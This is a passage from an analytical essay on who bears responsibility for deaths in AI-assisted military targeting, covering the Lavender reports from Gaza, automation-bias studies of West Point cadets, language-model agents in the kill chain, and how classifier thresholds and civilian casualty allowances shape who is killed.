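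To affect the outcome, the reviewer must be able to refuse without facing consequences that few people would accept, and the refusal must have some chance of changing what happens. If every rejected file goes to a second reviewer who passes nearly everything, the first reviewer's refusal usually changes only who signs the approval.

An approval can meet some of these conditions and fail others. General Shoup understood what SIOP-62 would do to China, but his objection didn't change the plan. By contrast, a missile crew with only coordinates can hold fire but has no way of knowing that it should. A reviewer who approves without evidence may be at fault but has not judged whether the house is a military target, so if anyone made that judgment, it was someone else.

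### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known account of a very short review comes from the six Israeli intelligence officers who described Lavender to the journalist Yuval Abraham. In The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, one of them recalls spending 20 seconds on each target, reviewing dozens a day, and feeling useless "apart from being a stamp of approval".

Those seconds were mainly for making sure that the person Lavender had marked was male, according to the passage of Abraham's report that Longreads (2024) reproduces. Abraham writes that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the software had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. According to testimony that Common Dreams quotes, reviewers at first checked that the machine had not made a mistake, but at some point came to rely on the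 automatic system.

On this account, the reviewer decides only whether the target is a man, not whether he belongs to Hamas. The reviewer can therefore reject a woman whom the software has marked, but a male shopkeeper wrongly marked as a militant will pass every time.

Checking fifty targets at 20 seconds each takes about 17 minutes, so the officer's figures don't suggest that the working day was too short for longer checks. The officer may have had other duties, and the demand for targets affects how long reviewers can spend on each one, but the figures are also consistent with the army expecting no more checking than this.

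A longer human review wouldn't necessarily have been fairer. One of the six said that everyone there had lost people in the attacks of 7 October 2023, and that the machine made it easier because it "did it coldly". A grieving analyst given an hour might have approved the same man, but would at least have had a chance to find out that he was a shopkeeper.

Israel's military disputes the account. On its website, the IDF (2024) says that a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorized intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to attack. It says the analyst must independently examine any suggestion from the Gospel, and nobody may treat a person's presence in Lavender as sufficient proof that he is a terrorist. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF added that commanders assess each strike individually, using all the information available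 beforehand.

Some of the military's account is compatible with what the officers said, because an army can have a rule that its staff ignore. The accounts also describe different parts of the process. If an analyst had already spent an hour on the evidence, a second person's 20-second look would be much less alarming. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) therefore asks whether anyone carried out a second layer of analysis and vetting after the machine's first look. But the accounts still conflict on one point. The officers reportedly had no duty to examine the underlying intelligence, whereas the military says its analysts always have one.

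RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully check the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to review each target were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made much of the decision when they chose those levels, before anyone reviewed a target.

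### The American assurance

American officials also stress that people make the decisions. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "we follow the law and humans make decisions", and that AI was "not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 similarly calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

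Hegseth's assurance is about who has the final say. It does not specify what evidence the commander must see or how long the review must last, so it would be true whether the commander spent a day on a target or 20 seconds. Lyngaas quotes Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, as saying that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders and their staff must work through decisions. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

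### Cadets, civilians and bad advice

The value of a final say depends partly on how reviewers respond to the software's advice. They may show automation bias, accepting a machine's recommendation without enough checking, or algorithm aversion, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. As an example of algorithm aversion, Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

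In an earlier study (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simulated military task. They found that the relationship between knowledge of AI and automation bias resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are often overconfident. The bias did not simply fall as people learned more about AI.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier 2022 sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

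Participants classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with partly hidden features and a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, they gave an answer and then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst. They were also told whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their first answer.

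Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had been through extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when it was still in training. For members of the public, the two rates were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Neither group treated AI and human advisers very differently.

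Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups were equally likely to reject correct advice from the AI, with rates of 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. The number of trials makes these figures hard to interpret. Since there were only two possible answers and half the advice was wrong, the AI should have contradicted a cadet's first answer in about 260 of the easier rounds. But the analysis includes 516 trials, nearly all the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice. Many of the apparent rejections may therefore be cases in which the AI agreed with the cadets and they had no reason to change their answer.

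Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. In their statistical model, knowing more about AI did not predict resistance to bad advice. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 percent, about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. The groups still differ after the model adjusts for practice scores, but people need to be able to do the task to check a recommendation.

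These results show that young officers in training can resist bad advice under time pressure, at least when they can see the evidence and know what to look for. A reviewer of Lavender's nominations, as the six officers describe the job, started from the recommendation, whereas the cadets formed their own opinion before they saw it. Membership in an armed group also isn't visible in a photograph, so the reviewer couldn't check it the way the cadets could compare a wing with a diagram.

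The AI in the experiment was also wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. A targeting system that is usually right might therefore make its reviewers less alert to its mistakes. The experiment also did not test whether participants would notice a danger that the AI had failed to mention, and no lives were at stake.

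Kahn and colleagues also argue that if an army's procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors are caused by senior officers' decision, not by the operator's bias. Even a reviewer with no automation bias might approve a bad target by following the rules. This point fits the reported use of Lavender.

### Six actions or one

Faas and colleagues studied how software that narrows people's choices affects their sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants, recruited online, watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and an alarm signalled that the participant should take over. Six possible actions then appeared on the screen, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six actions available or greyed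 out all but four, two or one as unsafe.

At the end, participants rated how responsible they felt on a seven-point scale. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than each of the other groups, but there was no significant difference among those with two, four or six. The number of available actions accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in participants' ranked answers, a large effect, calculated from the test statistic that Faas and colleagues report (H = 98.87). The same calculation gives about 21 percent for whether participants felt they had caused the outcome and 7 percent for how well they felt they understood it.

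Leaving participants only one action also improved performance, because the AI always kept the correct one in the first nine rounds. Narrowing the choice from six actions to four or two did not significantly improve it. Designers may therefore have to choose between better results and an overseer who feels responsible for them. Participants rejected all the actions offered in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because rejection could not save the drone.

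A person reviewing a strike with only an approve button and a reject button still has a real alternative, because rejecting a target can keep a family alive. The participants in the group with one action had no such alternative. If the reviewer's approval is hollow, it is more likely because the reviewer doesn't know enough to use the alternative.

The study also measured feelings of responsibility, which can be mistaken. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash, even those that looked sensible. Participants with two or more actions still felt more responsible afterwards than those with one, although none of them could have prevented that last crash. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", options that make no difference. An armed force could use them to make its officers feel responsible for strikes without giving them more control. Officers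 may also feel that they are only approving a strike when they have the power to stop it.

### Who frames the picture?

In both experiments, people chose the pictures and wrote the list of options. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic considers agents built on large language models, which would do more of this work themselves. These agents can plan a series of steps, use other programs and sensors, and revise the plan as results come in. An armed force might use them for data fusion, which means combining drone video, intercepted messages, patrol reports and other sources into a single view of the situation.

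Suppose a commander tells the agent that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks it to find out which. The agent divides the request into smaller tasks. It decides which cameras to consult, whether to send another drone, which of two conflicting reports to rely on, and when it has enough evidence to report back. It may also interpret the new images using its record of an earlier engagement. By the time the commander sees an answer, the agent has chosen what to look for and decided what the results mean. Davidovic calls these functions initiative and interpretation, and argues that handing them over displaces human judgment from the part of the kill chain that best explains why one target is hit and another is not.

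Davidovic doesn't think a human decision at the end of the kill chain solves the problem. In her comparison, a police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun. The officer leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere, and the prosecutor files charges in good faith. The prosecutor could have refused, but the best explanation for the wrongful charge is what the officer left out. Davidovic thinks human judgment has to be part of the explanation for a strike, and it isn't enough that the strike would not have happened without a person's consent.

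The argument depends on how armed forces use these agents, and Davidovic says it is unclear how far this use has gone. She cites the Pentagon's promise, in its January 2026 AI strategy, to develop agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". She also notes that there is no public evidence that Lattice, a data-fusion system from the defense company Anduril, is built around a language model. Her conclusion therefore doesn't necessarily apply to a system that marks vehicles with yellow boxes, where analysts may still choose what to examine and decide how the evidence fits together.

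A commander could answer that none of this is new, because commanders have always relied on staff to filter information. The staff behind SIOP-62 had discarded most of their catalogue of targets before President Kennedy received a briefing, and he could not have examined the remaining targets himself. If a person can't decide using information that someone else has filtered, then hardly any senior officer has ever decided anything. Davidovic's own example supports this reply, since the filter that misled her prosecutor was a human being.

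A commander who reads an AI agent's summary isn't necessarily worse informed than one who reads a summary by tired intelligence staff, and may be better informed if the agent makes fewer mistakes. A commander can rely on a summary and still make the decision. But a reviewer's ability to decide depends on whether they can check the underlying information when something seems wrong, and whether they have time to do so.

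But the reply doesn't show that a person made the choices inside the filter. When a staff officer leaves a report out of a briefing, the officer has judged that it didn't matter. The commander can ask why, and an inquiry can later examine whether the judgment was reasonable. If an agent leaves the report out, its developers and the commander may have shaped its general behavior without anyone considering that report. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* similarly argues that most earlier technology supplied inputs to human decisions, whereas AI "reaches the verdict itself". That is too strong for a system whose recommendations reviewers often reject after examining the evidence, but it is nearly true where they accept almost all of them.

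An armed force could try to restore human judgment by assigning people to supervise the agent's filtering. Davidovic doubts that they could follow its work in real time, because it would process too much material and change its plans too often, so they would need another AI tool to watch the first. The supervisors would then judge whether the software was performing as expected. Even if they did that well, they might never consider whether a particular house belonged to a militant.

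## Are thresholds and civilian casualty allowances decisions to kill?

If the people who supervise targeting software judge only whether it performs as expected, whoever set those expectations has a lot of influence over who dies. Armed forces express some of those expectations as numbers. A classifier threshold is the score above which a system labels a person or object a target. A civilian casualty allowance, fixed in advance, is the highest number of expected civilian deaths at which an officer at a given level of command may approve a strike. Lowering a threshold endangers people whom the software mistakes for fighters, while raising an allowance endangers people known to be civilians who live near a target.

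### How a threshold produces wrong names

A classifier of the kind the six Israeli officers described scores each person on how closely they resemble known fighters. Some fighters score low because they live quietly, and some civilians score high because of their relatives, their jobs or a second-hand phone. Somebody has to choose the cut-off above which the system labels a person as a target. A high cut-off misses many fighters. Lowering it finds more of them but also produces more false positives, people wrongly labelled as targets.

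Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. The base rate, meaning the share of fighters in the population, is 3 percent. A strict threshold finds 60 percent of the fighters and wrongly marks 0.3 percent of the other 970,000 adults. A looser one finds 80 percent of the fighters and wrongly marks 1 percent of everyone else. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold | Added by loosening |
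|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fighters marked | 18,000 | 24,000 | 6,000 |
| Others marked by mistake | 2,910 | 9,700 | 6,790 |
| Names on the list | 20,910 | 33,700 | 12,790 |
| Share of names that are wrong | 14% | 29% | 53% |

The strict threshold has a false-positive rate of only 0.3 percent, but 14 percent of the names on its list are wrong because the territory has about 32 other adults for every fighter. If 300,000 of the million adults were fighters, only about 1 percent of the names would be wrong at the same threshold. An official who said the strict system clears 99.7 percent of civilians and a critic who said one in seven of its targets is a mistake would both be right.

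The last column matters most to the person choosing between the thresholds. Among the people whom the looser threshold adds, civilians outnumber fighters. An analyst who checked a random sample of the whole looser list could miss this, because 71 percent of its names are right and most of those were already on the strict list. If the armed force attacks people at home, and each of the 6,790 wrongly added people lives with four others in a separate house, whoever loosens the threshold puts 33,950 people at risk in houses with no fighter in them, without knowing any of their names.

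### Lavender's numbers

Most of the public figures for Lavender come from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the report based on the six anonymous officers' accounts. Four of them said that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, they said, the army approved sweeping use of the lists after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were right.

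The remaining 10 percent is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, like the 14 and 29 percent in the example. It isn't a false-positive rate. If 10 percent of 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. If the system had also scored a million people who weren't militants, its false-positive rate would be only 0.37 percent.

The sample of 400 names was large enough for its purpose, since it would give a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. But a sample measures the error rate only at the threshold in use when staff draw it, and the officers said the threshold changed. One, a senior officer called B., said that on days without enough high-scoring targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". He also said that the number of names depended on where one set the bar for a Hamas operative, and that with a broad definition the machine listed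 police officers and civil defence workers. Unless the army took a fresh sample each time it lowered the threshold, the 90 percent result could not show how many of the people added were militants.

The size of the list is another reason to doubt the 90 percent accuracy figure. Before the war, US and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, according to The Guardian. If 90 percent of the 37,000 names were right, Lavender had correctly identified 33,300 militants, more than the highest estimate. The figures may still be compatible, since Lavender also looked for members of Islamic Jihad and the estimates may have been too low. Alternatively, the staff who checked the sample may have counted people with looser connections to Hamas as correct. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers labelled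 "Hamas operative".

Israel's military, the IDF, rejects this description. It says Lavender is a database, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. A later New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), partly supports each side. It reports that 16 soldiers and officials described databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, one of them code-named Lavender. Some officers said they confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. But three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military answered that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on the listing alone.

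So units may have used the same system in very different ways, which would explain some of the conflict between accounts. The testimony about scores has some support from a 2023 lecture, though the lecture was not about this war. In footage obtained by +972 Magazine, the head of the data science and AI center in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that the unit had first used in May 2021 to find "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He added that people of flesh and blood eventually take the decisions, so he evidently did not count setting the threshold as one of them.

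### Fifteen, twenty, a hundred

Two of the six officers also said that in the first weeks of the war they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. They said the army had sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill one senior commander. B. said the allowance for junior targets "went up and down", and remembered it falling to five after the first week and then rising again.

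Kingsley and his colleagues found firmer evidence for the higher figure. They interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reviewed military records, and checked the text of the orders with officers who knew it. Israeli protocols had four levels of risk, which allowed up to 0, 5, 10 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack, the high command made the highest level the default and authorized mid-ranking officers to use it, even against the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt, and the limit rarely reached 10.

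A second order, late on 8 October, let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day, or 25 strikes at 20 civilians each. The high command lifted the daily limit two days later. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in attacks on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry, and by late January they needed it for nearly all such strikes. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said it had consistently followed the law.

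An allowance caps the civilian deaths in each strike and also determines which houses officers can attack. Suppose five militants are each at home in a different house, with 0, 4, 8, 12 and 18 civilians. Under an allowance of 5, an officer may bomb the first two houses, which would kill 4 civilians. An allowance of 10 adds the third house and brings the deaths to 12. An allowance of 20 lets the officer bomb all five, and 42 civilians could die. Each increase exposes people in more crowded homes to attack, and they are likely to belong to large families or to be sheltering with relatives. B. complained that the limit of five had made attacks difficult, because "if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it".

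An allowance limits the number of deaths that officers expect, which can differ from the number that occur. Officers often lacked time to watch a building, so they used a crude model to estimate how many people were inside. The military had divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with its prewar level to estimate what share of residents remained. Officers then assumed that the same share remained in each building. If 16 people had lived in a house and a quarter of the sector's residents remained, they would expect four people inside.

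Sixteen people had lived in the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. When a strike on a nearby tunnel hit it in November 2023, 52 people were there, because dozens of relatives had moved in. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. Kingsley reports that the model would have predicted only a handful of people, because most of the neighborhood had left. The military rarely counted the dead after its strikes, so officers had almost no way of learning how wrong the model was. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) also found that four digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

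### The American figure of 30

For more than twenty years, the rank needed to approve a US strike has depended on how many civilians the strike is expected to kill. Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer, told Defense Daily how the practice began. On 7 October 2001, an armed Predator drone found the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, leaving his house in Kandahar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because four other people were near Omar and might have been civilians. Gersten's team believed the four were bodyguards. Omar drove away and the drone lost him.

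A few months later, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, held a conference to agree on civilian casualty limits in advance. If the limit was six and there were four people beside the target, the commander could go ahead and tell the lawyers to stand down. By Gersten's account, then, the limit was meant to settle the argument before anyone saw the target.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, reportedly had to approve any target with an estimate of more than 30 civilian casualties, according to Human Rights Watch. Marc Garlasco, who worked on the targeting, says in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up to 29 civilians to take out Saddam Hussein* that officers could accept up to 29 deaths in a strike on Hussein, but had to go to Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush at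 30. Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009) quotes a question from Senator John Kerry that gives the threshold as 50. The figure of 30 has better support because Defense Daily also reports it, but it is unclear whether a strike with exactly 30 expected deaths needed Rumsfeld's approval.

The referrals had some effect. A senior official told Human Rights Watch that Central Command had begun with more than 11,000 aim points, and that planners dropped many of them or found ways to reduce the harm. They ended with 24 to 28 targets where a strike was likely to cause heavy civilian losses, and briefed these up the chain of command to Bush. US forces hit 20 of them.

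American officers later called such a limit a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. In the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, it was zero for most targets until the end of 2016, but it could be 30 for a leader as important as Osama bin Laden. Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, sometimes telephoned General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, for authority to go up to 15. He said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100".

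The Pentagon removed these values from its doctrine in 2018 because, a spokesman said, it did not find them effective or useful. A Defense Department manual quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Russia’s Response to U.S. Aid* still describes procedures for presenting attacks with higher risks of incidental harm to more senior commanders.

### The case for calling the rule a decision

One argument for treating these numbers as decisions to kill is that the people who set them determine roughly how many people will die and what kind of people they will be. Suppose a general raises the civilian allowance from 10 to 20, knowing that officers will bomb nearly every house the new rule permits. The general can't predict whether a particular family will be home during a strike, but over several hundred strikes those differences mostly cancel out, and the death toll depends much more on the rule than on any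 single officer. Replacing all the officers with others who follow the same rule would change little, while restoring the old limit would spare most of the people in the houses that only the new limit allows officers to bomb.

A threshold works similarly. Killing a shopkeeper who scores 74 complies with a rule to attack every man who scores above 70, even though it defeats the rule's purpose. Where reviewers check only that a marked person is male, as some of the officers said, no later step corrects this mistake.

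Some of the evidence from Gaza fits the argument. Kingsley reports that Airwars, a group in London that monitors civilian harm, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That was almost five times as many as the group had documented in any comparable period anywhere since its founding a decade earlier. The increase can't be attributed to the allowance alone, since Israel was also attacking many more targets with heavy bombs and rarely gave the warnings it had used before. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, told Defense Daily that American campaigns provided strong evidence that a lower limit led to less civilian harm, but the article gives no figures.

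The officers' testimony suggests that the allowance could also replace judgment about individual strikes. They told +972 Magazine that the army applied the same allowance to all suspected junior militants without weighing the value of killing each one against the expected harm. If so, someone at a higher level had already accepted 12 expected deaths for any suspected junior militant, and the officer who approved such a strike did so without concluding that killing that particular militant justified them.

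### The case that a rule only permits

The main objection is that permission to kill up to 20 civilians doesn't require an officer to kill any. An officer with that authority can refuse a strike expected to kill three if the target is trivial, wait until the militant leaves the house, or use a smaller bomb. On this view, the allowance determines who may decide, and that officer must still weigh the expected harm of each strike against its military advantage. The IDF says its procedures require this, and that it does not make such assessments "categorically".

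Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told The Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate on some occasions and definitely wouldn't be on others, so nobody can set a tolerable number for a whole category of targets. Harrison was criticizing the reported Israeli practice, but her point also helps the people who set allowances. If no number can make a strike acceptable in advance, an officer who approves a disproportionate strike can't say that the number had already settled the matter. (The Pentagon has not always insisted on separate judgments. In its *Report to Congress on the Conduct of the Persian Gulf War*, the Department of Defense held that commanders could also weigh civilian harm in overall terms against a campaign's objectives.)

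An allowance can also save people. Without one, an officer who expected 25 civilian deaths might go ahead, but with a limit of 20 the officer has to ask someone senior. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that the American limits forced commanders to discuss what civilian harm was acceptable before entering a conflict. Retired general David Deptula, however, argued that the zero limit went far beyond what the law required and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. If he is right, a person who sets a very low limit also endangers people, though not the same people a high limit would endanger.

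Permitting a strike is different from ordering one, but how much that difference relieves the rule-setter of responsibility depends on what officers do with their permission. General Austin agreed every time Gersten asked, so the limit apparently never prevented a strike that Gersten wanted to carry out. In those cases, it determined only who had to approve the strike. But Gersten also had to think each strike was worth waking a general for, so the limit may have stopped him from proposing others.

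Israel's daily limit of 500 shows how a permission can start to resemble an order. Military officials called it a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the newspaper that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota they had to reach. An officer whose superiors are shouting for more targets will find it hard to treat an allowance as only a maximum. The people who set a permissive rule can usually foresee this, and their responsibility, like that of the planners in the previous cases, depends largely on what they could foresee. If most officers refused most of the strikes the rule permitted, the people who set it would have decided much less about who died.

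### Statistical and identified victims

People often care more about a known person in danger than about a larger number of unknown ones. They will spend a fortune to rescue one trapped miner but resist paying for safety equipment that would save several miners over the next decade. The trapped miner is an identified victim, while the others are statistical victims because we can predict that some miners will die but not which ones.

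A person who loosens a threshold knows the victims only as a statistic, while a crew watching children in a yard can see who they are. This may explain why the crew's act seems so much more like killing, but it's less clear that the difference should matter morally. The 6,790 people in the example are just as real as the children, and each will have been identified by the time a bomb arrives. If killing unidentified people were less wrong, an armed force could make its conduct better by preventing its officers from learning who would be killed.

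There is a more serious argument for treating thresholds and casualty allowances differently from decisions to kill. On this view, a policy should be judged by the chance of harm it gives each person and whether someone could justify that chance to them. When a government raises a speed limit, it expects more deaths, but each person's risk rises only slightly and everyone may gain from faster travel. The government could defend that change to each driver beforehand, but it could not defend selecting twenty drivers and having them killed, even if everyone else benefited just as much.

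Thresholds do badly by this standard. When an officer lowers the threshold, the classifier has already scored everybody, so the officer could print out the names of the people the change will add. Nobody could make such a list of the people who will crash when a speed limit rises. The people added by a lower threshold are statistical victims only because nobody has looked up their names. The risks are also unequal. The officers said that Lavender's mistakes included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, men who shared a name and nickname with one, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative. A lower threshold puts a large risk on these people and almost none on a woman with no such connections. They also gain nothing from it that would make the risk worth accepting.

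The victims of an allowance fall between the two kinds. A general who raises it doesn't know which families will die, but the officer who applies it has an address and perhaps a list of prewar residents. The officer may still know nothing about the people inside except the model's estimate of how many there are.

### Tolerance levels

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that some statistical deaths are nobody's fault. Their subject is autonomous weapons, but they start with the example of a bridge, which must withstand a certain load and a certain amount of bad weather. They call a system's required reliability its tolerance level. Setting it means weighing the cost of a stronger bridge against the bridge's value, the harm if it fails, and who would suffer that harm. An engineer who puts too much sand in the concrete is responsible if the bridge collapses.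 But if the bridge meets the right standard and falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is at fault.

With some products, a single failure can't show whether the standard has been met. One patient's hallucinations don't prove that a malaria drug is too dangerous, because the acceptable rate might be one patient in a thousand. Similarly, a strike on one shopkeeper can't show whether a classifier's threshold was too low, so anyone who investigates strikes only one at a time will miss the people who set the threshold.

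Simpson and Müller argue that in war, public authorities must regulate how reliably a weapon avoids civilians, engineers must build it to that standard, and commanders must use it only under the conditions the standard assumes. Each is to blame for deaths that result from failing in their duty. But even if everyone does what they should, a weapon might still attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and they argue that nobody would then be to blame for those deaths. The dead would still have had a right not to be attacked, and their families might still be owed compensation.

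An armed force can't escape blame by choosing a generous tolerance level, because the tolerance level is the reliability that morality requires, not whatever a commander will accept. Simpson and Müller require that the weapon expose the other country's non-combatants to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as is technologically feasible.

Simpson and Müller explain the first condition with a population of 20 million, each of whom has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but by raising a million people's risk fivefold. Simpson and Müller reject the second policy because the million could reasonably object to bearing more danger for others' sake. Foreign civilians could raise the same objection to a weapon that endangers them to protect its owner's soldiers.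 If the weapon makes the civilians safer too, they have no such objection, even if the soldiers benefit more.

Lavender, as the officers describe it, would probably fail both conditions. In earlier wars the army had marked only senior commanders for attack at home, after officers had built a case against each one by hand. The officers said it turned to software because it now wanted to attack tens of thousands of junior militants and could not build that many cases by hand. No human force could have found that many people, so the realistic alternative to Lavender was far fewer strikes on homes and less danger to civilians. Lavender might do better than a hypothetical human force attacking all the same people, since a grieving analyst also makes mistakes.

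Anyone who lowers a threshold to get more targets on a quiet day will struggle to meet the second condition, because the previous day's higher threshold shows that a lower risk was feasible. An armed force might answer that every fighter it misses may kill one of its soldiers. Simpson and Müller do not accept that as a reason to put more foreign civilians at risk. Their comparison leaves out the danger that missed fighters pose to the armed force's own civilians. Protecting those civilians would be a stronger defence of a lower threshold if someone could show that striking junior militants in their homes reduced the danger.

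Their theory fits allowances less well. Bombing a shopkeeper by mistake is a malfunction, but the relatives of a correctly identified militant die when the system works as planned. No improvement in the classifier would save them, and the person who sets the allowance can't describe their deaths as a system failure.

The people who make these choices also don't have to be senior. Officers in Gaza used tracking programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, that sent an alert when a marked man entered his family's home. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 new targets to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. It made sense to him at the time, but "in retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said. He also said that such decisions were not made at high levels.

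## How much do the campaign plan and the demand for targets settle?

The intelligence source added about 1,200 people to a tracking system because his side wanted more strikes than it was carrying out. A campaign plan creates that kind of demand, often before analysts have written most of the files.

### From aims to nominations

The Trump administration's goals in the 2026 war included reducing Iran's nuclear, missile and naval capabilities, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Planners turn a goal like this into target categories by asking what the capability depends on. A missile force needs launchers, storage sites, factories, fuel and officers who give launch orders. A plan might permit attacks only on launchers, or it might include factories too, which would endanger factory workers before anyone had picked a specific factory to strike. Stephen N R, in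 *Locked and loaded*, describes a US target list for a possible major assault on Iran that includes oil sites as well as nuclear and military ones. Attacking the sites on that list would put refinery workers in much more danger than a campaign against missiles alone.

Analysts then search each category for particular objects. They can run out of objects in a narrow category such as missile launchers, because a country has only so many, but may never run out in a broad one such as buildings that the enemy uses.

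The pace creates a demand for nominations because planners can work backwards from the number of strikes they want. Suppose they have the aircraft and weapons for 400 strikes a day, and reviewers pass 80 percent of nominated targets. Analysts must then nominate 500 a day to use all the aircraft. If reviewers pass only half, analysts must nominate 800. Stricter review therefore puts more pressure on the analysts, unless the commander is willing to leave some aircraft on the ground. The planners of SIOP-62 weren't willing to leave weapons unused, and found a target for every system due to enter service.

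### Did a shortage of targets limit bombing?

Some critics of military AI argue that air forces used to run out of targets, and that software has removed this limit. Just Security reports that Israel ran out of known targets in earlier wars, and that this is less of a barrier now that its forces use AI. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) cites +972 Magazine's finding that, before October 2023, the Israeli air force had run out of targets of military value by attacking 100 to 200 targets a day.

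The best-known figures come from Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's military. He said in 2023 that staff used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a new machine, usually taken to be the Gospel, produced 100 a day, which would be a 730-fold increase.

But neither figure fits the number of targets Israel attacked. Just Security reports about 25,000 targets in the first two months or so of the war, more than four times as many as in previous wars in Gaza. This suggests that Israel may have hit about 6,000 in an earlier war, which would have taken 120 years to prepare at 50 a year. The figure of 50 a year probably describes one slow, peacetime process and leaves out targets that forces found while fighting.

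The new figure of 100 targets a day is too low to account for all the targets in the campaign. Israel's military claimed more than 12,000 in the first 27 days, or about 440 a day. At that rate of 100 a day, the machine would have supplied 2,700 of them, less than a quarter. The rest must have come from existing lists, other software, troops in the field or a faster version of the same process.

According to the Lavender officers, commanders had also widened the category of people to attack at home to include junior militants. That change would have produced many new targets even if analysts had found them by hand, though far fewer than with software. The software and the broader category both added targets, so the Gaza figures can't show how many either would have added alone.

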